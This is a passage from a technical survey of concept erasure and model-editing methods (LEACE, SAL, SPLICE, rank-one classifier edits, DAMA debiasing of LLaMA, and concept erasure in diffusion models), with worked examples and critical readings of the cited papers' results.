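For normally distributed groups, the same calculation gives a rough upper limit on a linear attacker's AUROC. With 768 dimensions and a balanced concept, the limit is about 0.89 when the projection is fitted on 1,000 examples, 0.65 for 10,000 and 0.55 for 100,000. A real attacker would do worse because it has to estimate the remaining direction from its own data. In the CelebA tests, each projection was fitted on roughly 90,000 faces, and the linear attackers scored 0.538 to 0.554 on new faces, about as expected.

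A few thousand labelled CVs may be too few to hide gender well in a 768-dimensional representation, even if a probe on those CVs does no better than chance. TC-LEACE needs even more data, because it must estimate the difference within each task class. Tests with 5,000 labelled tweets suggest that SAL can usefully reduce bias with small samples, but reducing bias is a looser requirement than linear guardedness on new data.

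### Erasing during training

A network might suffer less damage if it could adapt to the projection during training. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, tested this in a system that compresses an image to 128 numbers, sends them over a noisy channel and classifies the image from what arrives. They compared fitting LEACE once, after training, with refitting it every five epochs (passes through the training data) so that the network and the projection changed together.

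On CelebA the task was to detect smiling and the concept was sex. On FairFace, another dataset of faces, the task was gender and the concept was race.

| Mean over five paired runs | Erasure during training | Erasure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, task accuracy | 0.863 | 0.607 |
| FairFace, task accuracy | 0.756 | 0.527 |
| CelebA, linear probe for sex | 0.538 | 0.502 |

Erasing after training hid sex slightly better from a linear probe, because the projection was fitted to the finished network. But it lowered task accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

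That damage is far larger than in other tests of LEACE. In He and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, LEACE usually reduced a linear classifier's AUROC by only a few hundredths, even for strongly associated attributes. The system that Eid and colleagues used differs in several ways that could matter. Its representation is much smaller and passes through a noisy channel. It also has a separate projection for each task label and selects one by predicting the label, so it applies the wrong projection when the prediction is wrong. The result is good evidence that this system needs to adapt to its projections, but it is a poor guide to how much damage erasure after training does in general.

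It is also unclear whether the erasure during training achieved much. When Eid and colleagues switched off all the privacy terms, including LEACE, a nonlinear attacker predicted sex with an accuracy of 0.553, the same as for the full system, and task accuracy rose slightly, from 0.865 to 0.873. Someone who knew only whether the person was smiling could guess their sex with an accuracy of 0.580. The attacker could therefore learn little about sex from the compressed representation even without erasure. A test of whether training with erasure protects a concept would need a network from which an attacker can predict the concept well when there is no erasure.

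## How does editing a classifier change what a concept leads to?

Classifier editing leaves a concept in the representation but changes the next layer's weights so that the layer gives a different output for it. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*. Their main example is an image classifier that uses wheels to recognise cars but fails when the wheels are wooden. The edit makes the layer respond to a wooden wheel as it does to an ordinary one, so later layers can still use wheels to recognise cars, scooters and trucks. Erasing "wooden wheel" could instead remove the evidence that there is a wheel.

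### A layer as a memory

The method comes from work on image generators. In 2020, Bau and colleagues showed that changing the weights of one layer could replace one kind of object with another throughout a generator's pictures, such as domes with trees.

They treated the layer as an associative memory, which stores pairs of keys and values. In an image network, a layer's input is a grid of vectors, one for each location in the picture. The vector at a location is the key k, and the layer's output there is the value v. For a linear layer, v = Wk. To turn domes into trees, one finds the key k\* for a dome and the value v\* for a tree, then changes W to a matrix W′ for which W′k\* = v\*. Later layers receive the representation of a tree wherever earlier layers detected a dome.

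Many matrices satisfy this equation, and most of them would also change the outputs for unrelated keys. Bau and colleagues therefore restricted the change to the form

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ.

- d is the direction that represents the concept in the keys.
- C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys from a large set of ordinary images. It resembles the covariance matrix Σ, but without subtracting the mean.
- Λ is a column vector that determines what the edit adds to the layer's output. It is the only unknown.

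The change is the product of one column vector and one row vector, so it is a rank-one edit.

### Why C⁻¹ limits side effects

A change of the form Λuᵀ adds Λ(uᵀk) to the layer's output for a key k, so uᵀk is how strongly the edit acts on k. Ideally, uᵀk is 1 for the concept direction d and close to zero for everything else.

The sum of (uᵀk)² over the ordinary keys is uᵀCu. Minimising this subject to uᵀd = 1 requires Cu to be a multiple of d, which gives

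u = C⁻¹d/(dᵀC⁻¹d).

Λ can absorb the denominator, which gives the formula above. For a linear layer and a single key, no higher-rank change would do less damage, because the minimisation problem is the same for each row of the change, so every row is a multiple of the same u.

The CV screener shows the effect of C⁻¹. Suppose its last layer has weights (1, 1) and we want the gender direction d = (1, 0) to add 0 to the score instead of 1. The data are centred, so C is proportional to Σ. Without C⁻¹, u is (1, 0) and the new weights are (0, 1). With C⁻¹, u is (1, −½) and the new weights are (0, 1.5). Including C⁻¹ reduces the mean squared change in the applicants' scores from 2 to 1.5.

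These scores match the frozen classifier's scores after SAL and LEACE, because a rank-one edit contains a projection and a target of zero adds nothing to it. With a nonzero target, an edit can map the concept direction to a different output, such as the output for another concept.

### Editing the wheel

For a classifier, the procedure has five steps:

1. Take an image of a car and mark the wheel with a mask. Make a copy of the image in which the wheel is wooden, either by hand or with style transfer, which repaints a region in the texture of another picture.
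2. Run both images through the network, and shrink the mask to the size of the chosen layer's grid to find the locations that cover the wheel.
3. At those locations, read the keys from the layer's input for the wooden wheel and the values from its output for the ordinary wheel.
4. Compute d, the leading eigenvector of the keys, which is the single direction that accounts for as much of them as possible. Compute C from the keys of ordinary images.
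5. Find the Λ that brings the layer's outputs for the wooden-wheel keys closest to the ordinary-wheel values.

Santurkar and colleagues treat a convolution, a normalisation and a nonlinear function as one layer, so the last step has no closed-form solution. They use gradient descent instead, and an edit takes a little over a minute.

Networks called ResNets have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output and can carry the representation of the wooden wheel past an edited layer. So in ResNets, the researchers edit only the last layer of a block and treat the skip connection as part of that layer's output.

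They compared editing with two kinds of fine-tuning, or further training on the new examples. Local fine-tuning changes the weights of the chosen layer, and global fine-tuning also changes every layer after it. Both use the image's class label, while the edit does not. If all the examples are cars, fine-tuning can reduce the loss by teaching the classifier that wooden wheels mean "car", which doesn't help it recognise a scooter with wooden wheels. The edit's target is the representation of a wheel, so it is less likely to bias the classifier towards cars.

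### Snowy roads and the word "iPod"

The first test concerned vehicles on snowy roads and used VGG16, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Santurkar and colleagues took one photograph of a police van, replaced the road with a snow texture, and edited the last convolutional layer so that it gave the same output for snowy road as for ordinary road. They then tested the classifier on about 130 real photographs of seven other categories in snow, including fire trucks, school buses and traffic lights. The edit reduced errors across several categories, while neither kind of fine-tuning did.

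An edit like this could reduce accuracy on categories for which snow is a useful clue, such as skis. Among ImageNet's 50,000 test images, 246 contained snow, and accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three images. The researchers had computed C from the same test set, so the edit was designed to spare the images used to measure its side effects, though with 50,000 images this probably made little difference. A more serious limit is that an average over 246 images could hide a large loss in one rare category. The researchers say the edit would be inappropriate if the dataset had classes that depend on snow.

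The second test used CLIP, which can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of possible categories. Goh and colleagues had found that CLIP would classify household objects as iPods if someone attached a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it. Santurkar's team reproduced this with a teapot, a mug, a flower pot, toilet tissue, a vase and a wine bottle. The word caused the errors, since blank paper caused none.

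An edit to the network made the written word "iPod" lead to the same output as a blank area. A single pair of images corrected every error, whether it showed a real teapot with a handwritten label or a can opener with typed text pasted on top. Local fine-tuning corrected only some of the errors. Global fine-tuning corrected most of them, but after training on the teapot it made the classifier associate "iPod" with teapots, and it also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures of iPods.

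The edit scored perfectly, but it was tested on only six objects and one word. An attacker could write a different word, and we can't tell from this experiment whether the edit would still help.

### The larger benchmark

To test more cases, Santurkar and colleagues built a benchmark from existing datasets. They used segmentation models, which label the region each object occupies, to find concepts such as grass, roads and wheels. They then used style transfer to give these regions one of eight appearances, including snow, graffiti, gravel and wood. They kept concepts whose alteration lowered accuracy by at least 15% in three or more classes. They excluded cases where the altered concept was essential to the class, such as the dog in a picture of a poodle, because a classifier can't reasonably be expected to identify the class after that change.

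Each edit used examples from one class, and the test included other classes with the same altered concept. The measure was the share of errors corrected,

(N_before − N_after)/N_before,

where N counts the mistakes on altered images that the classifier had recognised before the alteration. If an edit reduces the mistakes from 40 to 30, the score is 25%. If it raises them to 50, the score is −25%.

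With three examples, editing often corrected more than 20% of the errors in other classes. It also helped when the wooden texture in the test differed from the one in the examples. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the class used for training, but in other classes it typically caused more errors than it fixed. Using more examples, or allowing a larger loss of overall accuracy, often made this worse.

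This is good evidence that editing generalises better than fine-tuning on a few examples from one class, but weaker evidence that editing solves the problem, since it corrected only 20% of errors and some edits caused new ones. The researchers chose the layer and learning settings for each case using a validation set of altered images that included other classes. Fine-tuning had the same help, so the comparison is fair, but someone with only three examples would have to choose these settings another way. For the snow and iPod tests, the researchers used settings that had worked well on the benchmark.

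They also varied parts of the method:

- Removing the rank-one restriction made edits much less effective, probably because a less restricted change could overfit the few examples.
- Dropping the mask, and matching the two images' outputs at every location, improved the results. Away from the wheel, the two images are the same, so this also trains the layer to keep its existing outputs there.
- Editing later layers of VGG16 worked better than editing earlier ones.

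The second result makes it less clear that the method picks out one concept. If d also comes from the whole image, as its definition then implies, it doesn't necessarily represent a wooden wheel in particular.

### Choosing which layer to edit

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) later questioned the choice of the last layer. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, they edited eight layers of a ResNet-18 one at a time and found that the best layer to edit depended on the dataset and the fault they wanted to correct.

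The method predicts the best layer to edit from a corrupted image and a clean version of it. It moves gradually from one image to the other and measures each feature's attribution, which is how much the feature contributes to the change in the classifier's output. The attributions in every layer sum to the full change in output, so layers can be compared. The method then combines each layer's attributions with the direction C⁻¹k\* in which an edit would act, and edits the layer with the largest result. It repeats this until the two images give similar outputs or overall accuracy has fallen by more than a set limit.

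Yang and colleagues tested several kinds of fault. In the first, they planted a hidden trigger by adding a faint logo to some training images and giving those images a false label, so the logo later made the classifier choose that label. In the second, coloured patches appeared in some photographs of benign skin lesions but not malignant ones, so the classifier could use the patches as a shortcut. The third used Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird.

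| Test and number of image pairs | Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Last layer edited | Layer chosen by attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, CIFAR-10 (1) | Attack success, % | 99.94 | 73.07 | 2.57 | 1.34 |
| Trigger, ImageNet (1) | Attack success, % | 87.24 | 79.91 | 3.01 | 1.61 |
| Skin lesions (10) | Accuracy gained from patches, points | 26.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Waterbirds (10) | Worst-group accuracy, % | 62.90 | 63.12 | 66.84 | 69.18 |

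Most of the improvement in the first three rows comes from editing at all, and the choice of layer adds a little more. On ImageNet, editing the chosen layer also lowered overall accuracy from 69.05% to 66.77%, while editing the last layer lowered it to 67.87%. With 20 pairs, accuracy was 68.84% and the trigger worked only 0.12% of the time.

Results were weaker on Waterbirds, where even the better edit left worst-group accuracy more than 18 points below the overall accuracy of 87.68%. One direction may capture much less of what the classifier relies on there, because natural backgrounds vary while a logo is nearly the same in every image. The edit did cope with changes in the logo's position. When an edit used a trigger in one corner, triggers elsewhere in the image succeeded less than 10% of the time.

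The researchers checked the method's predictions by comparing the layer it chose with the layer that gave the best result when edited. The two layers matched 80% of the time for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and 50% of the time for EfficientNet-B4, but the researchers tested only a few models of each type. The method can also edit different layers in successive rounds, so its advantage over last-layer editing may not come entirely from finding the best layer.

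Yang and colleagues also argue that correcting a fault learned in training is safer than teaching a classifier about something new, like wooden wheels. They say that if the new key has a part outside the span of the keys used to compute C, the edit can't separate it properly from existing associations. But that part is at right angles to every key used to compute C, so it can't affect the layer's outputs for those keys. The danger seems instead to be to outputs for new images that share it, because C contains no information about how often that direction will occur. In practice, thousands of images with many locations each will usually span the whole space, but some directions may still be so rare in the sample that C gives little protection there.

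### Is the covariance term worth having?

Rank-one edits became a standard way to change facts in language models after Meng and colleagues adapted them in 2022. In these edits, the key represents the subject of a sentence, such as a company, and the value leads the model to a new fact about it. Two comparisons from 2026 tested what the covariance term C contributes by replacing it with the identity matrix, and they reached opposite conclusions.

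In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) tested edits that make a small language model predict a chosen word or word fragment in a particular context. In this model, C⁻¹ kept the edit specific to that context. Without it, the target rose to fifth place among the model's predictions in the intended context, but the edit also promoted it seventy times as far in all other contexts.

Even with C⁻¹, a rank-one edit changes a whole layer and may not be the least damaging option. Oskin found that installing the same kind of association in a single spare unit brought the target into the top ten while doing about a fortieth as much damage to the model's other predictions.

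Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that C⁻¹ can stop an edit from generalising. They changed several facts about the same subject at once, then asked the model about them in different wordings. Rephrasing a question changes the key slightly. C⁻¹ magnifies directions that are rare in ordinary text, so this small change can become a large change in the layer's output. The average change was 26.1 with C and 17.4 with the identity matrix in its place. The edited model stopped giving the new answer reliably when the change exceeded about 23.3.

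Their full method, which also optimises the new value over several phrasings, raised success on instruction-style questions from 75.5% to 86.7% for the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The score for leaving unrelated facts alone fell only from 63.8% to 63.3%. They explain this by showing that the keys of different subjects are almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.04 in one comparison, so an edit along one key has little effect on the others, even without C⁻¹.

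In the formula Liu and colleagues use, C penalizes changes to old outputs. Replacing C with the identity changes the size of that penalty as well as the directions the edit protects, so some of the difference between the two versions might disappear if each had its own best setting.

Still, the two results are compatible. C⁻¹ prevents side effects when keys overlap, but mostly causes instability when they don't. Keys in an image classifier probably overlap a lot, because they often come from a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Two vectors without negative coordinates are at right angles only if no coordinate is nonzero in both. This suggests that C⁻¹ is more useful for the wheel edit than for Liu and colleagues' facts, although neither comparison tested an image classifier.

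The data used to compute C also affects how well edits generalize. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same update to language models that generate text by filling in masked words. Computing C from partly masked text, which these models normally process, rather than complete text improved the transfer of edits to paraphrases by 2.6 percentage points. Similarly, someone preparing a classifier for snowy roads might do better to include more snowy images when computing C, since only about 0.5% of ImageNet's test images contained any snow.

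### One pair of images or thousands of labels

SAL, LEACE and SPLICE may need tens of thousands of labelled examples to hide a concept well on new data. An edit needs one pair of images, plus a large set of unlabelled images to compute C.

If one can make a pair of examples that differ only in the concept, an edit based on that pair is less likely than one based on labels to change a feature that merely correlates with the concept. A car with an ordinary wheel and the same car with a wooden wheel differ only in the wheel, whereas the average difference between women's and men's CVs is partly a difference in profession.

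Making the pair is much harder for a property like gender. One can swap the names and pronouns in a woman's CV, but it isn't obvious what the rest of the CV would have said if she had been a man. An edit based on the swap might leave subtler cues untouched. It also can't guarantee linear guardedness, because d comes from a single pair and need not be parallel to Cov(x,z). Santurkar and colleagues judged their edits by the classifier's predictions, which is the right test for the snowy-road edit but would not show that information is hidden.

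The editor must also know which concept is causing the errors. The benchmark's image alterations can help identify it by showing which classes the network recognizes less accurately when a concept is repainted. Changing the grass lowered VGG16's accuracy on croquet balls by 25% but didn't affect its accuracy on collies. The effect also depends on the network. Altering trees lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on three-toed sloths by more than 30%, but lowered VGG16's by less than 5%.

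## How is a projection folded into a layer's weights?

Folding a projection into a neighbouring layer's weights gives the same outputs as applying it separately if the projection and the layer are consecutive linear operations. Networks often have other operations between or around the two, so it matters where the projection goes.

### The new weights and bias

Suppose that an edit replaces x with Px + b, and that the next layer computes Wx + c, where c is the layer's bias. After the edit, the layer computes

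W(Px + b) + c = (WP)x + (c + Wb).

The folded layer therefore has weights WP and bias c + Wb. If the projection acts on the deviation from the mean μ, the offset b is μ − Pμ, and the new bias keeps the layer's average output the same.

In the running example, the CV screener's score has weights (1, 1). The CVs are centred, so folding doesn't change the bias. The last column shows what folding would add to the bias if the CVs averaged (3, 2) instead.

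| Method | Folded weights | Added to the bias if the mean is (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| SAL | (0, 1) | 3 |
| LEACE | (0, 1.5) | 2 |
| SPLICE | (0, 2) | 1 |

The original average score would be 5. Without the new bias, it would fall to 2 after SAL, 3 after LEACE and 4 after SPLICE, so a screener with a fixed threshold would reject more applicants.

Folding the projection into the next layer leaves x itself unchanged. Linear classifiers can no longer find gender in that layer's output, but a probe trained on x finds it as easily as before. This kind of folding therefore doesn't help someone who wants to share x without revealing the concept.

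Folding the projection into the weights also saves little time. Removing one direction at run time takes about 2d multiplications, compared with d² for a square weight matrix, so with 768 dimensions it adds about 0.3% to the layer's multiplications. Folding is more useful because the edited network keeps the original's format, so any software that could run the original can run it, and nobody has to remember to apply the projection.

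### Projecting a layer's output

A projection can also come after the layer. If the layer's output Wx + c becomes P(Wx + c) + b, the new weights are PW and the new bias is Pc + b. Here P must be fitted to the layer's outputs.

Projecting a layer's input can have a very different effect from projecting its output. The CV screener has a single output, the score x₁ + x₂, whose covariance with gender is 1. The only projection of a single number that removes this covariance is multiplication by zero, which deletes the score. Folding LEACE in on the input side leaves a score of 1.5x₂, because the projection can treat the two coordinates differently before the layer adds them.

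### A rank-one edit contains a projection

The rank-one edit used for classifiers has the form W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ, where d is the concept's direction and C is the sum of kkᵀ over ordinary inputs k. If the layer is linear, we can require W′d = v\* exactly, where v\* is the output we want for the concept. Solving for Λ gives

Λ = (v\* − Wd)/(dᵀC⁻¹d),

and substituting this into the formula gives

W′ = W(I − d dᵀC⁻¹/(dᵀC⁻¹d)) + v\*dᵀC⁻¹/(dᵀC⁻¹d).

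The matrix in brackets is a projection that sends d to zero, which removes the layer's old response to the concept. The remaining term estimates how much of d an input contains and adds that amount of v\* to the output as the new response.

Now set v\* to zero, centre the inputs, and let d be s = Cov(x,z). C is then proportional to Σ, and the constant of proportionality cancels. The edit becomes

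W′ = W(I − ssᵀΣ⁻¹/(sᵀΣ⁻¹s)),

which is LEACE folded into W. Santurkar and colleagues do not describe their edits this way, and in practice the edits differ from LEACE. They take d from images of the concept instead of from labels, leave the inputs uncentred when computing C, and fit Λ through a nonlinear function.

Folded LEACE also makes the smallest possible mean squared change to the layer's outputs. To hide a concept from linear classifiers applied to the output, any new weights W′ must satisfy W′s = 0. The mean squared change is a sum over the rows of W′ − W, and the earlier argument for C⁻¹ shows that each row of this difference should be a multiple of (Σ⁻¹s)ᵀ. The solution is WP, where P is the LEACE projection. The same result follows from the proof in *LEACE* that its projection is the best one under every inner product. If we measure distances between representations using the matrix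 WᵀW, the distance between Px and x is the distance between the outputs WPx and Wx.

This minimum is over all weights, including those produced by projecting the output, so folding LEACE in on the input side never changes the output more than fitting LEACE to the output does.

For a binary concept and a binary task, SPLICE is also a rank-one edit. It requires W′s = 0 and W′q = Wq, where q is Cov(x,y). In the running example, this subtracts (1, −1) from the screener's weights, leaving (0, 2) as before. The subtracted vector has a dot product of 1 with the gender covariance (1, 0) and 0 with the profession covariance (1, 1).

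### When folding is exact

The algebra requires that there be no nonlinear operation between the projection and the layer. If the network computes Px, replaces negative numbers with zero and then multiplies by W, a single matrix usually can't replace both P and W. One can still fold P into the previous layer if P directly follows that layer's multiplication.

Normalisation causes the same problem when it depends on the input. Many language models divide each representation by its root mean square before passing it to a layer. For a CV with x = (2, 1), applying SAL first gives (0, 1), which normalisation turns into (0, 1.41). Normalising first gives (1.26, 0.63), which SAL turns into (0, 0.63). A projection fitted before the normalisation therefore cannot be folded into the weights that follow it, but one fitted to the normalised representation can. Batch normalisation is easier because it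 uses fixed constants at run time, which makes it an affine map.

A skip connection bypasses a projection folded into the weights. A block with a skip connection outputs x + f(x). Projecting x at run time gives Px + f(Px), but folding P into the first layer of f gives x + f(Px), which still contains the original x. Projecting the output of f doesn't fix this, because it changes only what the block adds to x.

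One could fold the same projection into every layer that adds to the sum, including the first, and add the offset only once. The whole sum would then stay within the projection's range. But Cov(x,z) usually changes with depth, so the projection's kernel would have to contain the covariances from every depth, and it might delete much more than a separate projection at each depth would.

Several layers often receive the same vector. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each attention layer multiplies its input by query, key and value matrices, so P must be folded into all three to match a run-time projection. Some networks also use one matrix in two places, typically to turn words into vectors at the start and vectors into word predictions at the end, so folding a projection into that matrix for one use also changes the other.

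A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of locations, and at the edge of an image it usually fills the missing locations with zeros. A run-time edit adds the offset b only to real locations, but the folded bias includes the offset's contribution from the whole patch, so it adds too much wherever part of the patch lies outside the image. With a 3×3 patch, three of the nine locations are outside along an edge and five in a corner. Correcting this requires separate biases for the border locations. Filling the border with a different constant wouldn't work, because that would require a vector v with Pv + b = 0. Since b = μ − Pμ lies in the kernel of P, no such v exists unless b is zero.

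A layer applies the same weights to every word and every location, so an edit meant for only some of them can't be folded into the weights. An edit that depends on each input's label, such as Oracle LEACE, can't be folded in either.

As in concept scrubbing, one must fit the projections layer by layer, each with the earlier ones already in place. To check the finished network, one can confirm that its outputs differ only by rounding error from those of the version that applies the projections at run time, given the same inputs.

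### Removing gender bias from LLaMA

DAMA is a method for reducing gender stereotypes in language models by folding projections into their weights. In *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023) applied it to four sizes of Meta's LLaMA models. DAMA edits feed-forward layers, which process each word separately and end by multiplying by an output matrix W. A skip connection then adds the result to the word's representation.

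To choose which layers to edit, the researchers gave the model prompts in which a profession, such as lifeguard, leads to a pronoun. They added noise to the profession, then restored the original output of one feed-forward layer at a time and measured how this affected the choice between "he" and "she". In the model with 7 billion parameters, the middle-to-upper layers had a clear effect at the end of the prompt and seemed to carry less information about factual gender. The edit covers nine of its 32 layers. For each layer, DAMA does the following:

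1. For each prompt, record the vector that enters the output matrix and multiply it by W to get the layer's output.
2. Use gradient descent to find the outputs that would make the model continue with "he", "she" or "they", with a penalty for disturbing its other predictions.
3. Use partial least squares, a regression method, to find the directions in the recorded outputs that are most closely associated with the pronoun outputs. For the 7B model, keep the first 256.
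4. Project these directions away and store PW in place of W.

To measure bias, Limisiewicz and colleagues used two ratings of how male or female each word is, one by stereotype and one by definition. They regressed the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" on the two ratings. A coefficient of zero means no linear relationship between that rating and the difference, once the other rating is accounted for. The last column of the table gives accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

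| Model | Stereotype: before, after | Factual gender: before, after | ARC-Easy, %: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.235, −0.005 | 0.320, 0.038 | 69.1, 68.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.270, 0.148 | 0.351, 0.222 | 70.6, 70.3 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.265, 0.105 | 0.343, 0.172 | 72.9, 71.6 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.249, 0.185 | 0.316, 0.251 | 73.9, 67.7 |

DAMA removed the stereotype almost completely from the smallest model, but it also removed 88% of the effect of factual gender, so the edited model would have little tendency to follow "king" with "he". In the larger models, both coefficients fell by less, again by similar proportions.

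The placement of the projection probably contributes to this. "Lifeguard" and "king" both make a layer push the output towards "he", and DAMA removes that push regardless of which word caused it. An edit on the input side could affect the two words differently, because the layer's inputs for them are different.

On WinoBias, the edit reduced the 7B model's accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 40.3 to 31.5 points. Most of the bias remained on this test, even though the stereotype coefficient was zero on another type of prompt. The edit also made the model slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text, raising its perplexity from 26.1 to 28.9. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights instead raised perplexity to 51.1 and left a stereotype coefficient of 0.144.

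The 65B model lost 6.2 points on ARC-Easy and 4.0 on the harder ARC questions, although the paper reports that larger models' performance did not deteriorate. Extending the edit to the last two layers also worsened both bias and perplexity, apparently because those layers normally counteract the stereotype.

To support the method, Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that, among all weights whose outputs avoid the deleted directions, a projected least-squares solution best maps the recorded inputs to the pronoun outputs. To apply this to PW, they have to assume that the trained weights W already solve that least-squares problem. This is doubtful, since the pronoun outputs come from a separate optimisation and the model never produced them. Even without this assumption, the outputs of PW are the closest to the original ones among all outputs that avoid the deleted directions.

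Neither result supports the further claim that other associations stored in the layer are unaffected. The projection removes 256 directions from the layer's output for every input, including inputs unrelated to gender.

### Separating stereotypes from facts

A successor paper, *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025), replaced partial least squares with LEACE, which determines the number of directions automatically. The number is still large because the concept label here is a whole vector, the output that would produce a particular pronoun. In Llama 2 13B, the edits removed between 304 and 782 directions from each of twelve layers.

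They also tried to protect factual gender. They prove that LEACE leaves the covariance with factual gender unchanged if that covariance is orthogonal to the covariance with the stereotype and the two labels are independent given the representation. Since these conditions are unlikely to hold, their full method, 2DAMA, sorts directions by how much they covary with each label. It leaves a direction unchanged if its covariance with the stereotype is small enough relative to its covariance with factual gender. This protection is looser than SPLICE's.

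| Edit | Llama 2 13B: stereotype | Factual | Llama 3 8B: stereotype | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.244 | 0.322 | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| DAMA | 0.099 | 0.160 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| DAMA with LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 | 0.084 | 0.157 |
| 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.209 |

2DAMA keeps more factual gender information than the other edits, but it also keeps more of the stereotype. In Llama 2 13B this is a reasonable tradeoff, since compared with LEACE alone, the factual coefficient is 0.047 higher and the stereotype coefficient is 0.021 higher. In Llama 3 8B, the stereotype coefficient rises slightly more than the factual one (0.056 against 0.052), so 2DAMA is mostly a weaker edit.

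In Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA erased about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype from each edited layer's output, but the model's stereotype coefficient fell by only half. Skip connections are a likely reason, because the projections restrict only what twelve feed-forward layers add to the representation, and gender information from earlier layers and from the attention layers bypasses them. Some of the gap may also come from testing on professions that were not used to fit the edit.

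Projecting a layer's output with LEACE gives the smallest least-squares error, subject to zero covariance with the concept, only among edits that act on the layer's existing output. The theorem for DAMA with LEACE omits this restriction, and the CV screener is a counterexample. Projecting the screener's single score deletes it, with a mean squared error of 6, but the weights (0, 1.5) produce a score that also has zero covariance with gender and an error of only 1.5. LLaMA's feed-forward layers have more inputs than outputs, so fitting LEACE to the inputs might do less damage there too, although it would require estimating a larger covariance matrix.

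Factual gender is especially important in translation because languages such as Czech and German mark the gender of most professions. The researchers edited ALMA-R 13B, a translation model based on Llama 2, and tested whether it gave professions the right grammatical gender. The table's stereotype gap is the difference in score between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical cases, and its gender gap is the difference in score between men and women.

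| Edit | German: stereotype gap | Gender gap | Czech: stereotype gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 3.7 | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| DAMA with LEACE | 20.5 | 10.0 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| 2DAMA, strict threshold | 22.6 | 3.3 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| 2DAMA, loose threshold | 22.1 | −10.1 | 22.4 | 7.2 |

LEACE alone reduced stereotyping but made the translations much less accurate for women than for men. A looser threshold, which protects more factual gender, reduced this side effect in Czech but reversed the gap in German, so the threshold seems to need tuning for each language. The bias appears to be partly shared between languages, since an edit fitted to German prompts reduced stereotyping in Czech more than an edit fitted to Czech prompts did.

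### Erasing concepts from image generators

A projection is easier to fold into the weights of a text-to-image diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a prompt. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and cross-attention layers multiply these vectors by key and value matrices to bring the text into the image. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, the vectors are not normalised again before this multiplication, so a projection of them can be folded directly into the matrices. But many cross-attention layers receive the same vectors, and the projection has to be folded into all of them.

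Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, used this to remove artistic styles and objects. Their method, SAFER, aims to erase a concept even when the prompt doesn't name it, since a model that no longer responds to "Van Gogh" may still imitate him when asked for "Starry Night". SAFER first learns an artificial word whose vector reproduces the style of a reference painting, then inserts this word into many prompts. The leading singular vector of those prompts' text vectors is the direction to remove. SAFER repeats this with more paintings to find more directions, multiplies the projections together, and merges the product into the weights.

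Multiplying projections doesn't fully remove all of the directions unless they are at right angles. Suppose the network removes direction v and then direction u. The second step can put some of v back. The product sends v to zero, but if the cosine between u and v is 0.9, a vector along u keeps 39% of its length. Directions taken from similar paintings by one artist probably overlap. A single projection that removes the whole plane containing u and v would avoid the problem.

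The order of multiplication depends on whether the text vectors are rows or columns. With the column vectors used here, the merged weights are WP. Chen and colleagues write PW, which is correct for row vectors multiplied by the weights on the right. With column vectors, PW would project the layer's output instead of its input. If W is square, the wrong order produces no error message.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAFER reduced the similarity between generated "Van Gogh" images and his real paintings from 0.89 to 0.30, a lower score than any of the five other methods tested achieved. But the similarity of other styles to their own originals also fell, from 0.68 to 0.48. The object tests erased each of ten categories in turn and checked the images with a classifier.

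| Average over ten categories, % recognised | Erased object | Its synonyms | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 83.6 | 98.6 |
| MACE, a fine-tuning method | 8.5 | 10.5 | 97.4 |
| SAFER | 8.2 | 8.0 | 91.1 |

SAFER handles synonyms slightly better than MACE but does considerably more damage to other objects, so it is hard to accept Chen and colleagues' conclusion that SAFER offers the better balance. Their experiments on styles and objects also do not test their claim that no one can disable the edit after deployment.

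*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the protection of other concepts an exact constraint. An earlier closed-form method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), gives the erased concept a neutral output and penalises changes to the outputs for a list of other concepts. It minimises the total squared error, so it may leave errors on the listed concepts when that improves erasure. Zhang and colleagues prove that the more a listed concept overlaps with the erased one, the more its output must change.

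Their method has two steps. Let e be the text vector of the concept to erase. The first step projects e onto the span of some safe concepts, which gives a substitute e\*. The second step finds the smallest change to the weights that turns the output for e into the output for e\* and leaves the output for every listed concept unchanged. We can write the solution as

W′ = W(I − (e − e\*)uᵀ),

where u is the part of e at right angles to all the listed concepts, scaled so that uᵀe = 1.

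This method closely resembles SPLICE, which also chooses a vector u orthogonal to the directions it preserves. The main difference is that SPLICE uses Σ to limit the change on typical inputs, while this method picks the shortest u. Both work poorly when the erased concept nearly lies in the protected subspace, because u must then be very long. Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting only the leading directions of the list, and they bound the resulting error for the listed concepts.

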